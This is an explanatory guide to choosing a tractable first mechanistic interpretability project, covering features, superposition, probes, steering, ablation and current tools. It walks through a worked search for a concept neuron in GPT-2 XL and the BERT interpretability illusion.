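# Choosing a tractable first project in finding features inside language models

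## What a feature is and what makes a search for one feasible

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Training adjusts these numbers, billions of them in a modern language model, until the model predicts text well, and no one has to understand how it does so. Researchers look for parts of the computation that they can describe in words. One such part is a feature, a property of the text that the model represents internally, such as "this is Python code" or "this number refers to a group of people".

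Searching for a feature is a common first project. It takes little mathematics beyond vectors, and a small model runs on one rented graphics card. It is also easy to do badly, because a pattern found in an afternoon can look convincing and still be wrong. The difficulty of a search depends a good deal on how language models store information.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The space before a word is usually part of the token, so " Claire" mid-sentence may be one token, while "Claire" at the start of a line splits into "Cl" and "aire". GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, splits "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into ten tokens.

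The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. Each layer in turn reads the residual stream and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score (a logit) to every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

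Each layer of such a model, known as a transformer, contains two blocks. The attention block copies information from earlier positions to later ones. It never copies backwards, so words that come after a token cannot explain what happened at that token. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and they divide into units simple enough to write down. For a residual stream vector *r*, one neuron contributes

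Act(*w*_in · *r*) × *w*_out

Here *w*_in and *w*_out are vectors that the model learned in training, each with as many entries as *r*. The dot product *w*_in · *r* measures how far *r* points along *w*_in. Act is the activation function, which lets large positive numbers through and cuts negative ones to roughly zero. The number Act(*w*_in · *r*) is the neuron's activation. The block sums the contributions of all its neurons and adds the total to the residual stream.

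Suppose a neuron detects "ice cream". Let *a* be a direction for "the current token is cream" and *b* a direction for "the previous token was ice", both of length one and at right angles. Let *w*_in = *a* + *b*, and suppose the neuron subtracts 1.5 before applying Act (real neurons have a learned constant like this). When both properties are present, the neuron gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and fires. When only one is present, it gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and a simple Act returns zero. If *w*_out raises the score of " sundae", the neuron does so only when "cream" follows "ice".

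### Features, directions and superposition

"Feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three working definitions and tentatively favoured an odd-looking one, in which a feature is a property that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still found no satisfying formal definition. A first project can use the term loosely, provided it distinguishes the property from the place where somebody thinks they found it. For example, "this is Python code" is a feature, and neuron 1,204 is a place where it might be represented.

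Most searches assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, a fixed vector that the model adds to its activations, scaled by how strongly the property is present. If two features have strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂ and directions *W*₁ and *W*₂, the activations contain *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, from a strong version, that all of them do. The weak version has a lot of support, but the strong one is false for some models. A direction is therefore a sensible first guess, but failing to find one does not prove that the feature is absent.

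A neuron is also a direction, one that lies along an axis of the MLP's hidden layer. That axis may mean something in particular because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such favoured axes, so its individual coordinates mean nothing in particular. As Elhage and colleagues point out for word vectors, one could multiply the vectors by an invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically.

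A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but text has far more properties than that. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The smallest case uses one dimension for two features, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first is present, at strength 0.8, the model stores 0.8. Reading back along the two directions gives 0.8 and −0.8, and setting negatives to zero recovers 0.8 and 0 exactly. If both are present, at 0.8 and 0.5, the model stores 0.3 and the second feature is lost. But if each appears independently in 5 passages out of 100, they occur together in only 1 passage out of 400, so saving a dimension is worth the occasional error.

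Elhage and colleagues observed this in tiny networks trained to compress 20 artificial features into 5 numbers and then rebuild them with the formula *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W x* + *b*), where ReLU turns negatives into zero. Networks without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, and so did networks with the ReLU when the features were usually present. As the researchers made the features rarer, the networks with the ReLU began to store more than five, at first in opposed pairs like the one above and then in more elaborate arrangements. This shows that superposition can occur, but the data were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

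Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to label GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons with short explanations written by GPT-4. The explanations accounted for more than half of a neuron's variation in only 5,203 cases, under 2%. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, since a network with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features, but it is only one possible explanation. The post describes a four-neuron network that learns to multiply *x* by *y*. A natural method uses the identity *xy* = ¼[(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²], so some neurons respond to the sum and others to the difference. Anyone who varied *x* and *y* one at a time would find neurons that respond to both and call them polysemantic, although the network has more than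 enough neurons for its two features.

Neurons are convenient to examine, but a single neuron is often a poor match for the feature being sought. Researchers therefore also search among arbitrary directions in activation space, sometimes with sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions).

### Responding, responding only, and being used

Suppose a neuron fires on base64, the strings of letters and digits that encode binary data in links and attachments. Someone who calls it "a base64 neuron" may mean that it responds to base64, that it responds only to base64, or that the model uses it to predict base64. These claims require different evidence, and beginners switch between them without noticing.

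Twenty strongly activating passages that are all base64 are good evidence that the neuron responds to base64, but almost no evidence that it responds only to base64, because they come from the extreme end of its range. At half that strength, it might fire on hexadecimal numbers, or on unrelated text such as recipes. Checking this takes a large body of ordinary text and an independent way to mark the base64 in it, so that one can count both the base64 the neuron misses and the other text it fires on. This is much easier for base64, which a short program can recognise, than for sarcasm.

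A neuron could track base64 perfectly even if no later layer uses its output. To find out whether the model uses the neuron, a researcher has to change its activation and check whether the model's predictions get worse on base64 and stay the same on other text. If the predictions on base64 don't get worse, the result is ambiguous, because the model may spread the feature over several neurons and lose little when one is removed.

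Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers in the field, including experienced ones, have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They propose checking whether a description predicts what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried yet.

### The basic tools

The easiest way to start is with top-activating examples. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the passages on which a neuron responds most strongly, and reads them for a pattern. This can reveal features the researcher didn't know to look for, but the results are very easy to misread. A neuron labeled "cutlery" may respond only to forks, and one labeled "romance novel" may respond to fiction in general if most of the fiction in the collection is romance. The next step is therefore to test the guess by writing new passages, some that should activate the neuron and some that should not, and by swapping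 in synonyms or deleting words until the guess fails. Sharkey and colleagues point out that arbitrarily chosen directions also often yield plausible-looking explanations, so a clear pattern is weaker evidence than it seems.

A linear probe works in the opposite order, starting with a chosen feature and looking for where the model represents it. The researcher collects passages with and without the feature, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights are a candidate direction. Because the method needs labels, it can find only features that somebody has already thought of. It also overfits easily. With 500 passages and 768 numbers for each, a linear classifier can almost always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The probe therefore has to be judged by its accuracy on passages held back from training.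 A second probe trained on shuffled labels is a good check, since it should do no better than chance on those passages. Even a probe that passes shows only that the activations correlate with the feature, and the model may not use that information.

Steering tests whether a direction can change behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, and compares the output with what the model writes without the addition. A large effect shows that later layers react to the addition, but not that the model produces that direction in ordinary use. Adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction will also disturb the output.

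To learn what the model relies on, researchers remove or replace some of its activations. Ablation sets them to zero, to an average, or to their values on an unrelated passage. Activation patching takes the replacements from a carefully matched passage. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, researchers run the model on "the capital of Italy is", save some activations, and insert them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", those activations carry something that distinguishes the two countries. This test can't detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Both methods can also push a model into states that never arise in normal use, and those states cause some of the damage that researchers observe.

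The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream of a middle layer to show which next tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. The same multiplication works on a single neuron's output weights, *w*_out. For example, a neuron that helps to predict base64 should raise the scores of tokens common in base64. This method is quick because it needs only one matrix product and no new text, but it captures only direct effects on the output. If a middle-layer neuron acts through later layers, its token scores can look like noise.

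### Free software in late 2026

None of this requires building tools. TransformerLens, a Python library, lets users save, edit or replace any internal activation of an open model as the model runs. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving the AI company Anthropic because he was frustrated with the tools available to independent researchers. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced the largest change in the library's history in April 2026. Earlier versions re-created every model inside the library, and support for new models lagged. Version 3.0 wraps the original code from Hugging Face, the main repository of open models, and supported about 9,000 models at release.

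The loading function used in older tutorials adjusted a model's weights by default to simplify analysis. The new one leaves the weights unchanged, so activations may differ from those in a 2023 notebook unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

nnsight, whose version 0.8.4 dates from November 2026, does much the same job for any model written in the PyTorch framework. Its users write ordinary Python against a layer's output as if they already had it, and reading out a layer or zeroing it takes one line. The same code can run remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research computing project funded by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF's *Get Started* describes the service as free for researchers who register for a key, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 among the models on offer. For people who run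 very large open models on their own hardware there is also *vllm lens*, which trades flexibility for speed.

Neuronpedia is a website that requires no code. Anyone can browse top-activating examples, type in text to see which features respond, and steer some models from the browser. Users can search more than 50 million directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders, in models that include Gemma, Qwen, Llama and GPT-2 Small, but not the larger GPT-2 models. In August 2026 the site's founder released the software behind it. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard points at which the software can read or change a model, and a calculator that works out which graphics card a model needs. A beginner will probably get the most from the calculator.

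### A small exercise: steering towards happiness

One standard exercise uses several of these tools and takes about a day. A chat model writes 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. The student runs all 64 through GPT-2 Small and records the residual stream at a middle layer, leaving out the first token of each prompt, whose activations are abnormally large. Averaging within each group gives two vectors of 768 numbers, and subtraction gives the candidate direction:

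*v* = (average over happy prompts) − (average over sad prompts)

What the two groups share, such as being short English sentences, largely cancels. What differs on average remains.

The student then gives GPT-2 some neutral openings to continue, and at every step replaces *r* at the chosen layer with *r* + α*v*. Here α sets the strength of the change. The student needs to search carefully for a good value, because α has no effect when it is too small and tends to produce repetitive nonsense when it is too large. Another language model rates each continuation for happiness, and the average rating should rise as α increases from zero.

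If adding *v* makes GPT-2 Small write text that the rater calls happier, that is all the student has shown so far. Subtracting the sad prompts' average activations from the happy prompts' keeps every average difference between the two groups, wanted or not. If the happy prompts mention weddings and the sad ones funerals, *v* may be partly a wedding direction. New prompts matched by topic, such as a wedding that went well and a wedding that went badly, would show this in minutes. A random vector of the same length is a fair comparison because it shows how far any disturbance shifts the ratings. Another is to put a cheerful sentence before the opening and leave the activations alone. A steering method has to beat this baseline for anyone to prefer it. The rater should not know how each text was produced, and it should also score fluency, because repetitive text such as "happy happy happy" can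 earn full marks for mood.

The student can then test whether GPT-2 itself uses *v* by removing that direction. The student rescales *v* to length one, calls the result *u*, and replaces *r* with *r* − (*r* · *u*)*u* while the model processes cheerful text that somebody else wrote. If the model's predictions worsen on the cheerful text, and worsen less on neutral text, the direction matters to how the model ordinarily makes predictions. If nothing changes, *v* is still useful for changing the model's output from outside, but that is a smaller finding.

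### What makes a search tractable

Here, a project is tractable if the researcher is likely to get a checkable answer with the time, compute and skill they have. This depends on the researcher as well as the question, so a project that suits a laboratory may be infeasible for a student with one free weekend. Five criteria cover most of what makes a project tractable: whether the researcher has access to the model's internals, what resources one experiment needs, how soon it gives feedback, whether the results could show that the idea is wrong, and whether the researcher would learn something if the idea failed.

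Access depends mostly on whether the weights are public. A model sold through an interface returns only text and perhaps some probabilities, which rules out every tool described above. Access to open models has become much easier, but they still differ in how much groundwork other people have done. Choosing a model that already has top-activating examples or trained sparse autoencoders can save weeks.

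A researcher can estimate the compute a project needs by multiplying the compute for one experiment by the number of experiments. Patching each layer of the largest GPT-2 takes 48 runs for each pair of prompts, while patching each neuron takes about 307,000. Patching every neuron may be no more informative, and a beginner who starts with layers can narrow the search before testing neurons. Nanda argued for TransformerLens on the grounds that many open problems need only a small model in Colab, Google's hosted notebook service. These estimates support that claim as long as the project doesn't train anything large.

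A probe trains in seconds, but writing the labelled passages it needs may take a week. This is a good reason to begin with features that a program can detect, such as dates or Python comments, because the labelling is then automatic and each idea can be tested within the hour. Fast feedback matters more to a novice than to an expert, because a novice's guesses are worse and more of them fail before one works. Two hours without learning anything is a reasonable point at which to change approach.

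A project needs a possible result that would show it wrong, and attractive projects fail this test more often than any other. "Find an interesting neuron" does very well on access, cost and speed, but no result could count against it. A few hours of testing could disprove the claim "This neuron fires on at least 90 in 100 Python comments and on fewer than 1 in 100 other lines." The threshold is arbitrary, but writing it down before looking at the data makes the test meaningful.

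The last test is whether the student would learn something from a failed search, since most first ideas fail. A student who looks for a "French city" neuron and finds none has learned very little. The model may lack the feature, spread it over many neurons, or split it into Paris, Lyon and Marseille, or the passages searched may have contained too few cities. Training a probe on the residual stream first helps narrow down the explanation. If the probe succeeds and no single neuron matches it, the student can report that the model stores the information but that no one neuron carries it. If the probe also fails, the problem is probably the passages or the layer, so the student knows what to check next.

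## Looking for concept neurons in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL

In December 2022 Neel Nanda began posting 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability, a series for people who wanted to enter the field and didn't know where to start. He graded the problems from A to D. An A problem should take someone with the basic skills a few days to two weeks, and a B problem at least several weeks. A C problem could take up a two- or three-month internship, and a D problem is an ambitious idea that still needs planning. Nanda called these estimates very rough, and put a star on the problems he found exciting.

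The ninth category, on features in language models, includes two similar problems. Problem 9.2, rated A, is to look for "interesting conceptual neurons" in the middle layers of larger models. Problem 9.21, rated B, is to look for abstract neurons like those OpenAI researchers had found in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP had neurons for Christmas, sadness, teenagers, anime and Pokémon. Nanda suggested the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, but warned that such features might appear only in much larger models, so the search "may be doomed".

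Neither problem makes a good project as written. No result could count against 9.2, and failing to find a Christmas neuron would be as uninformative as failing to find a "French city" neuron. The workable version lets the researcher choose any feature, as 9.2 does, but adds a claim about one neuron that a test could refute.

### Why the middle layers

The advice to look in the middle layers came mostly from a 2022 Anthropic paper on SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. In the early layers, the researchers found many neurons that join tokens into larger units, such as " Donald" and " Trump", or " social" and " security". Some early neurons respond to a token only in a particular context, such as " die" in one language but not in another. In the late layers, they found neurons that turn words back into tokens. For example, " nappies" takes three tokens, "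 n", "app" and "ies", and once the model has selected the word, late neurons raise the score of each token in turn. In the middle layers of the larger models, they found neurons that seemed to respond to what the text meant.

The best-known of these responded to numbers that implicitly refer to groups of people. In the text "The bus driver checked on the passengers. All 40", for example, " 40" counts people, although no noun follows it. Detecting this takes much more than recognising a word, because the neuron must combine the fact that the current token is a number with information about passengers, which an attention block has to bring from the previous sentence.

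GPT-2 XL's neurons may be harder to interpret than those in the SoLU models because it uses GELU, a standard activation function. The SoLU researchers also judged neurons by whether their top-activating examples shared a pattern, which does not show that a neuron responds only to that pattern. Probing experiments on other models give some support for looking in the middle layers. They found features such as "this is Python code" mostly in middle-layer neurons, and signs of heavier superposition in the first quarter of the layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, numbered from 0, so the middle third (layers 16 to 31) is a reasonable place to begin.

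### What the search costs

Each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers has 6,400 neurons, which makes 307,200 in all. The model has about 1.5 billion parameters and fits in 3 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a million tokens take about

2 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 3 × 10¹⁵ operations

A graphics card that sustains 3 × 10¹³ operations a second would finish in 100 seconds. Loading text and recording activations might bring the total to ten minutes.

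Storage is a bigger problem. Saving every neuron's activation on every token, at two bytes each, would take

307,200 × 10⁶ × 2 bytes ≈ 614 GB

Almost none of the activation data is worth keeping. The usual solution is to keep only the 20 highest activations seen so far for each neuron and discard the rest as the model processes the text. That leaves about 6.1 million entries, which take up 37 MB with two bytes for each activation and four for its position in the text.

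A million tokens is not much text, however. If a feature occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the sample contains about 100 cases, but a feature a hundred times rarer might turn up only once. Running a billion tokens on the same card would take about 28 hours, which is still practical. Reading the results would take much longer. At one minute each, the 102,400 neurons in layers 16 to 31 would take one person about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year.

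### Choosing a neuron

Nanda had already computed the 20 passages that most strongly activated each neuron in a range of models, and his website, Neuroscope, showed them on a separate page for each neuron. He also wrote a tutorial for building an interactive version, in which a user types in text and sees how one neuron responds. For a first project, he suggested browsing until something looked interesting and then testing it interactively.

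The difficulty with browsing is knowing which neuron to look at. *Interactive Layerscope*, a small project that extended Nanda's tool, reports that its developers were "stymied" by this choice. It displays a whole layer's response to a prompt so that a user can pick out the neurons that stand out. Its example shows layer 7's response to a list of powers of ten.

The student can also narrow the search by starting with a feature, such as whether a number counts people. The student writes some passages in which a number counts people and some in which it counts other things, runs them all through the model, and ranks the neurons by how well they separate the two groups. This takes seconds, but some neurons will separate the groups by luck. With five passages of each kind, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten get the highest activations, so a neuron unrelated to the feature has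 a 1 in 252 chance of activating more on all five people passages than on any of the others. Among 102,400 neurons, about 406 would be expected to do this by luck. With ten passages of each kind, the chance falls to 1 in 184,756, and the expected number of lucky neurons falls to about one half. The student should therefore write at least ten of each, and then test the top-ranked neuron on new passages.

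Writing more passages won't remove a systematic difference between the groups. If every passage about people describes an accident, a neuron that responds to accidents will still pass the test.

Nanda preferred browsing, because someone who starts with a feature can find only what they expected. That's a fair point for somebody cataloguing a model, but a beginner with two weeks would probably do better to spend an afternoon browsing, choose a promising feature, and rank the neurons for it.

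### Testing the guess

Suppose one neuron in layer 24 ranks first, and the 20 passages that activate it most strongly all contain numbers that count people, mostly in news reports of accidents. At least four explanations fit: the neuron might respond to numbers that count people, to numbers of casualties, to numbers that count anything, or to any number in text about people. The student can distinguish between these with a few test sentences containing " 40", provided they first write down what activation each explanation predicts at that token.

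| Text up to the number | Counts people | Counts casualties | Counts anything | Number near people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bus driver checked on the passengers. All 40 | high | low | high | high |
| The crash injured the passengers. All 40 | high | high | high | high |
| The storm damaged the parked cars. All 40 | low | low | high | low |
| The choir will rehearse in room 40 | low | low | low | high |

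Every explanation predicts the same result for the second sentence, so it is useless here, although it looks like the most natural test because it resembles the top-activating examples. The first sentence tests the casualties explanation, the third tests whether any count is enough, and the fourth tests whether a number near a mention of people is enough. All four end in the same token, so the number can't explain a difference in activation. They also put the relevant context before the number. If a student compared "40 survivors" with "40 miles", the words that differ would come after the number and couldn't affect the neuron's activation on it.

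Each row needs ten or twenty differently worded versions. The student can then commit to a claim, such as "on new sentences, this neuron's activation exceeds 2 on at least 45 of 50 numbers that count people and on at most 5 of 50 other numbers", before writing the new sentences. The cut-off of 2 also has to come from the earlier sentences.

Editing the text token by token shows which parts of a passage matter. The student can cut tokens from the front until the activation collapses, to find the shortest text that still works, and can replace each remaining token with a random one. Swapping "passengers" for "tourists" or "nurses" checks whether the neuron depends on a word or on its meaning. Editing only whole words can lead to a subtle error. Nanda gives the example of a neuron that activates at the end of "Eiffel Tower", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower".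 The neuron might need only " E", "iff" and " Tower", but deleting either word would still stop it, so the student could wrongly conclude that it detects the Eiffel Tower.

Small edits can also change how the text splits into tokens, so that the student reads the activation at the wrong position. A safer method is to split the text with TransformerLens, edit the resulting list of tokens, and check that each entry is still a single token.

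The next step is to check ordinary text and weaker activations, because the strongest passages in one dataset can suggest a different meaning from those in another, as happened with a neuron in BERT. This is easier for GPT-2 XL than for most models because OpenAI has published data on its neurons. According to the project's entry on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, each neuron has a file with its top-activating passages, random samples from several ranges of activation, and a completely random sample. If half of the passages with middling activations contain numbers that count people and the rest are about football, the neuron is polysemantic, and the claim can cover only its strongest activations.

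Finally, the student should compare the neuron with a linear probe on the residual stream at the same layer. If the probe identifies people counts in 97% of new passages and the neuron in 75%, the neuron carries only part of the feature.

### Checking the effect on the output

So far the tests show what activates the neuron. Whether it affects the model's predictions is harder to tell in layer 24 than in the last layer, because 23 more layers follow. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix is still a quick check worth doing. A list of favoured tokens with " people" and " survivors" near the top would be unexpected support for the guess, but a meaningless list would not be evidence against it.

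Ablation is more informative. The student collects ordinary passages with numbers, replaces the neuron's activation at each number with the neuron's average activation, and measures how far the model's probability for the actual next token drops. The drop should be larger after numbers that count people than after other numbers. The student should repeat this with ten other neurons from layer 24 that activate about as strongly on the same passages, since ablating any active neuron may lower the probability somewhat.

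Patching gives a sharper comparison. The student runs the passenger sentence, saves this one neuron's activation at " 40", and inserts it into the run on the parked-cars sentence. If the score of " people" then rises relative to " vehicles", the neuron carries some information about what the number refers to.

Both tests will most likely show a very small effect, and a beginner shouldn't treat that as failure. "This neuron responds to numbers that count people, misses about a quarter of them, and has no measurable effect on the next token" is a good result for an A problem, and more careful than many claims about neurons. A week is enough for all of this if the student drops the first candidate as soon as it fails.

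### How the list steered people and what they took up

Each post in the series explained why its area mattered, warned of common mistakes and linked to code. Nanda also rated the problems so that a newcomer could quickly rule out most of them. He told the audience of his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* that it was partly an ad for the series. Jay Bailey put the problems into a shared table, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, with columns for finished work and for people who had started. A volunteer called Kunvar made a version in Coda, an online document tool, that users could filter by difficulty. This version has 339 rows because it splits some of the problems, and its numbering differs slightly (problem 9.21 is 9.22 there).

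Of the neuron category's 63 rows in Coda, 25 have an A, 32 have a B, and none has a D, so the category looked especially suitable for beginners. But the grades measured time and difficulty, and the stars measured Nanda's interest, so neither showed whether a problem had a clear end. For example, finding an interesting neuron has an A, while searching for neurons whose first explanation turns out to be wrong has a B. The B problem is arguably the better first project, and anyone who properly tests a result from the A problem will end up doing it anyway.

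People took up the problems slowly. *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a question on a play-money prediction market, put the number with existing work at 12 in July 2023. By 2025, about 19 of the first 98 rows in the spreadsheet listed some work, though several entries were partial, such as a course project or a hackathon result. At least four of the seven beginner problems on small algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list, had an entry, but none of the eight problems on understanding neurons in toy language models did. In the Coda version, nobody had signed up to work on any of the 63 problems in the ninth category.

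These tables undercount the work people did, because someone who spends a weekend on Neuroscope and learns a lot has little reason to register it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in 2024 that lists like Nanda's had been very useful to people entering the field. Still, the contrast between the sorting and neuron projects makes sense. A researcher who trains a small model to sort lists knows what the model computes and can tell when an explanation accounts for it. A search for interesting neurons has no such clear endpoint, so there is less to write up.

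### The lists that followed

In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the series saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. As an example of what it lacked, he gave sparse autoencoders, which had become one of the field's most active areas. Later work had also overtaken some of the old problems. One was to find out whether GPT-3 could find the pattern in a neuron's top-activating examples, and within months OpenAI had used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL.

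Apollo Research's interpretability team published a list in 2024, partly because Nanda's was more than a year and a half old. The team had generated the ideas while deciding what to work on next, so most of them concern sparse autoencoders or transcoders (small networks trained to imitate an MLP block using a few active latents at a time). The list has no difficulty ratings, and many ideas require the reader to know how to train such networks already. But the team named the person who proposed each idea and invited readers to get in touch.

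The ideas vary a lot in how concrete they are. One is to ask what a feature is. Another is to check whether sparse autoencoders learn pairs of latents that point in opposite directions, which would suggest that they had split one two-sided feature in half. This check is very tractable for someone who has the sparse autoencoder. A commenter on the post had already run it on one with 256,000 latents, trained on GPT-4, and found that only 286 latents had a nearly opposite partner.

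In February 2025, Nanda published a set of research directions for applicants to his mentoring program. By then he had become less excited about sparse autoencoders too, which he had given as his reason for retiring the old list about seven months earlier. The new directions included models that reason at length before answering, the effects of further training on a model, and methods that beat simple baselines on a real task. They have no grades or starter exercises, but a few are very easy to begin. One is to keep the first few lines of a model's written reasoning, let the model continue again from there, and see whether it reaches the same answer, which requires no access to the model's internals. Another is to examine a single latent in depth, including the cases it misses, which is a more thorough version of problem 9.2 with a latent in place of a neuron.

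Sharkey and colleagues' long review, written for the whole field, covers what keeps current methods from producing practical benefits. It explains why problems matter better than the other lists do, but it is the least useful for deciding what to work on next, since many of its problems would take a research group years. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives newcomers a roadmap that starts from the kind of question they want to answer, which may help someone who has not yet settled on neurons, latents or circuits.

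*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) advertised opportunities to contribute alongside a release of models that translate activations directly into text. Projects like this come with software and with people who want the result, but the people who built the tool largely choose the question.

Nanda's list offered complete beginners dozens of small tasks with an estimate of how long each would take, and none of the later lists replaces that. A sensible approach in late 2026 is to take an exercise from Nanda's list and a research question from someone working on it now.

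### Exercise or research

The GPT-2 XL search is still a good exercise. It costs little, each idea takes minutes to test, and students get into the habit of writing down predictions before looking. GPT-2 XL itself is now optional. Its main attraction is OpenAI's public data, and anything found in it may not hold for current models. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, on 9 November 2026 the site added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community. A student who is happy with another model can browse neurons on Neuronpedia and use the current software for everything else.

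The release also returned Neuronpedia to its original subject, neurons. The site began by crowdsourcing explanations of them, then turned to sparse autoencoders when researchers did.

Finding one more interpretable neuron no longer counts as research. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL. It found over 1,000 with high-scoring explanations but judged most of those not very interesting. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several AI agents together to explain neurons that respond to more than one concept. A student will label fewer neurons than such systems can, and a single label was never very useful.

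However, researchers are studying neurons again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace how a model reaches its output. This weakens a common reason for abandoning neurons, which was that explanations would involve too many of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents closely match individual neurons. Each of these latents reads and writes in nearly the same directions as one neuron, and its activations track that neuron's. The most active neurons in a block explained most of its computation and were about as interpretable as the latents. The remaining latents varied with the random seed used in training, but they represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did, so the result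 doesn't make transcoders redundant.

These papers differ from problem 9.2 mainly in that they compare large numbers of neurons with an alternative. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* did something similar within the GPT-2 family by looking for neurons that recur across separately trained models, on the theory that such neurons are more likely to matter.

A beginner can turn this exercise into a small piece of research in the same way. For example, the student could draw 30 neurons at random from those in layers 16 to 31 that have high-scoring machine-written labels. For each label, the student would write 20 new passages that fit it and 20 that narrowly miss, then count how often the neuron responds to each kind. At two hours per neuron, this would take about a week and a half of full-time work. The results would estimate from 30 neurons how often a high-scoring label fails on text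 that wasn't used to produce it. Either a high or a low rate would be useful to people who rely on such labels.

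## A neuron that seemed to mean one thing: claims drawn from too few examples

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reads a whole sentence at once and outputs vectors, not text, for other programs to use. One of these vectors, a list of 768 numbers, can represent the whole sentence. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) investigated whether single entries of that vector had a meaning. They called each entry a neuron, although the entries come from the output of BERT's final layer, not the hidden layer of an MLP block.

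Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three datasets, but the meaning was different each time. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those with the highest values for the neuron asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, run through the same model, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of online novels, the top sentences had characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

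### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

To find out how common this was, the researchers took sets of ten sentences from four collections with 624,712 sentences in total. Some sets held the ten top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some held the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and some held ten sentences drawn at random. Two people looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which collection the set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

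| Ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Patterns were much more common in top-activating sentences than in random ones, but a random direction produced them as often as a neuron did. This makes sense because these neurons resemble the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no favoured axes. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that neuron 221 is special. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

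Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. One is that the collections occupy such separate regions of BERT's vector space that a linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. Another is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be alike. In the same way, the ten northernmost houses in a town are probably neighbours and may all be student flats, while the ten northernmost in the next town may be farms, even though "north" doesn't mean student flats or farms.

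The third reason is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets.

A few odd sentences also ranked near the top for many neurons. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the top places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing these questions did not eliminate the illusion.

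Some of BERT's directions do carry a stable meaning, but the top ten sentences were a bad way to find them. The researchers sorted sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each common word appeared in each fifth. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the count rose or fell steadily across the fifths in all four collections. If the order of the fifths were random, this would happen to fewer than one pair in ten million.

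The same thing happens with MLP neurons in models like GPT-2. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a neuron in a model with 70 million parameters fired on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But across 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Using more text doesn't help, because the top 20 examples become more extreme and less like what the neuron usually responds to.

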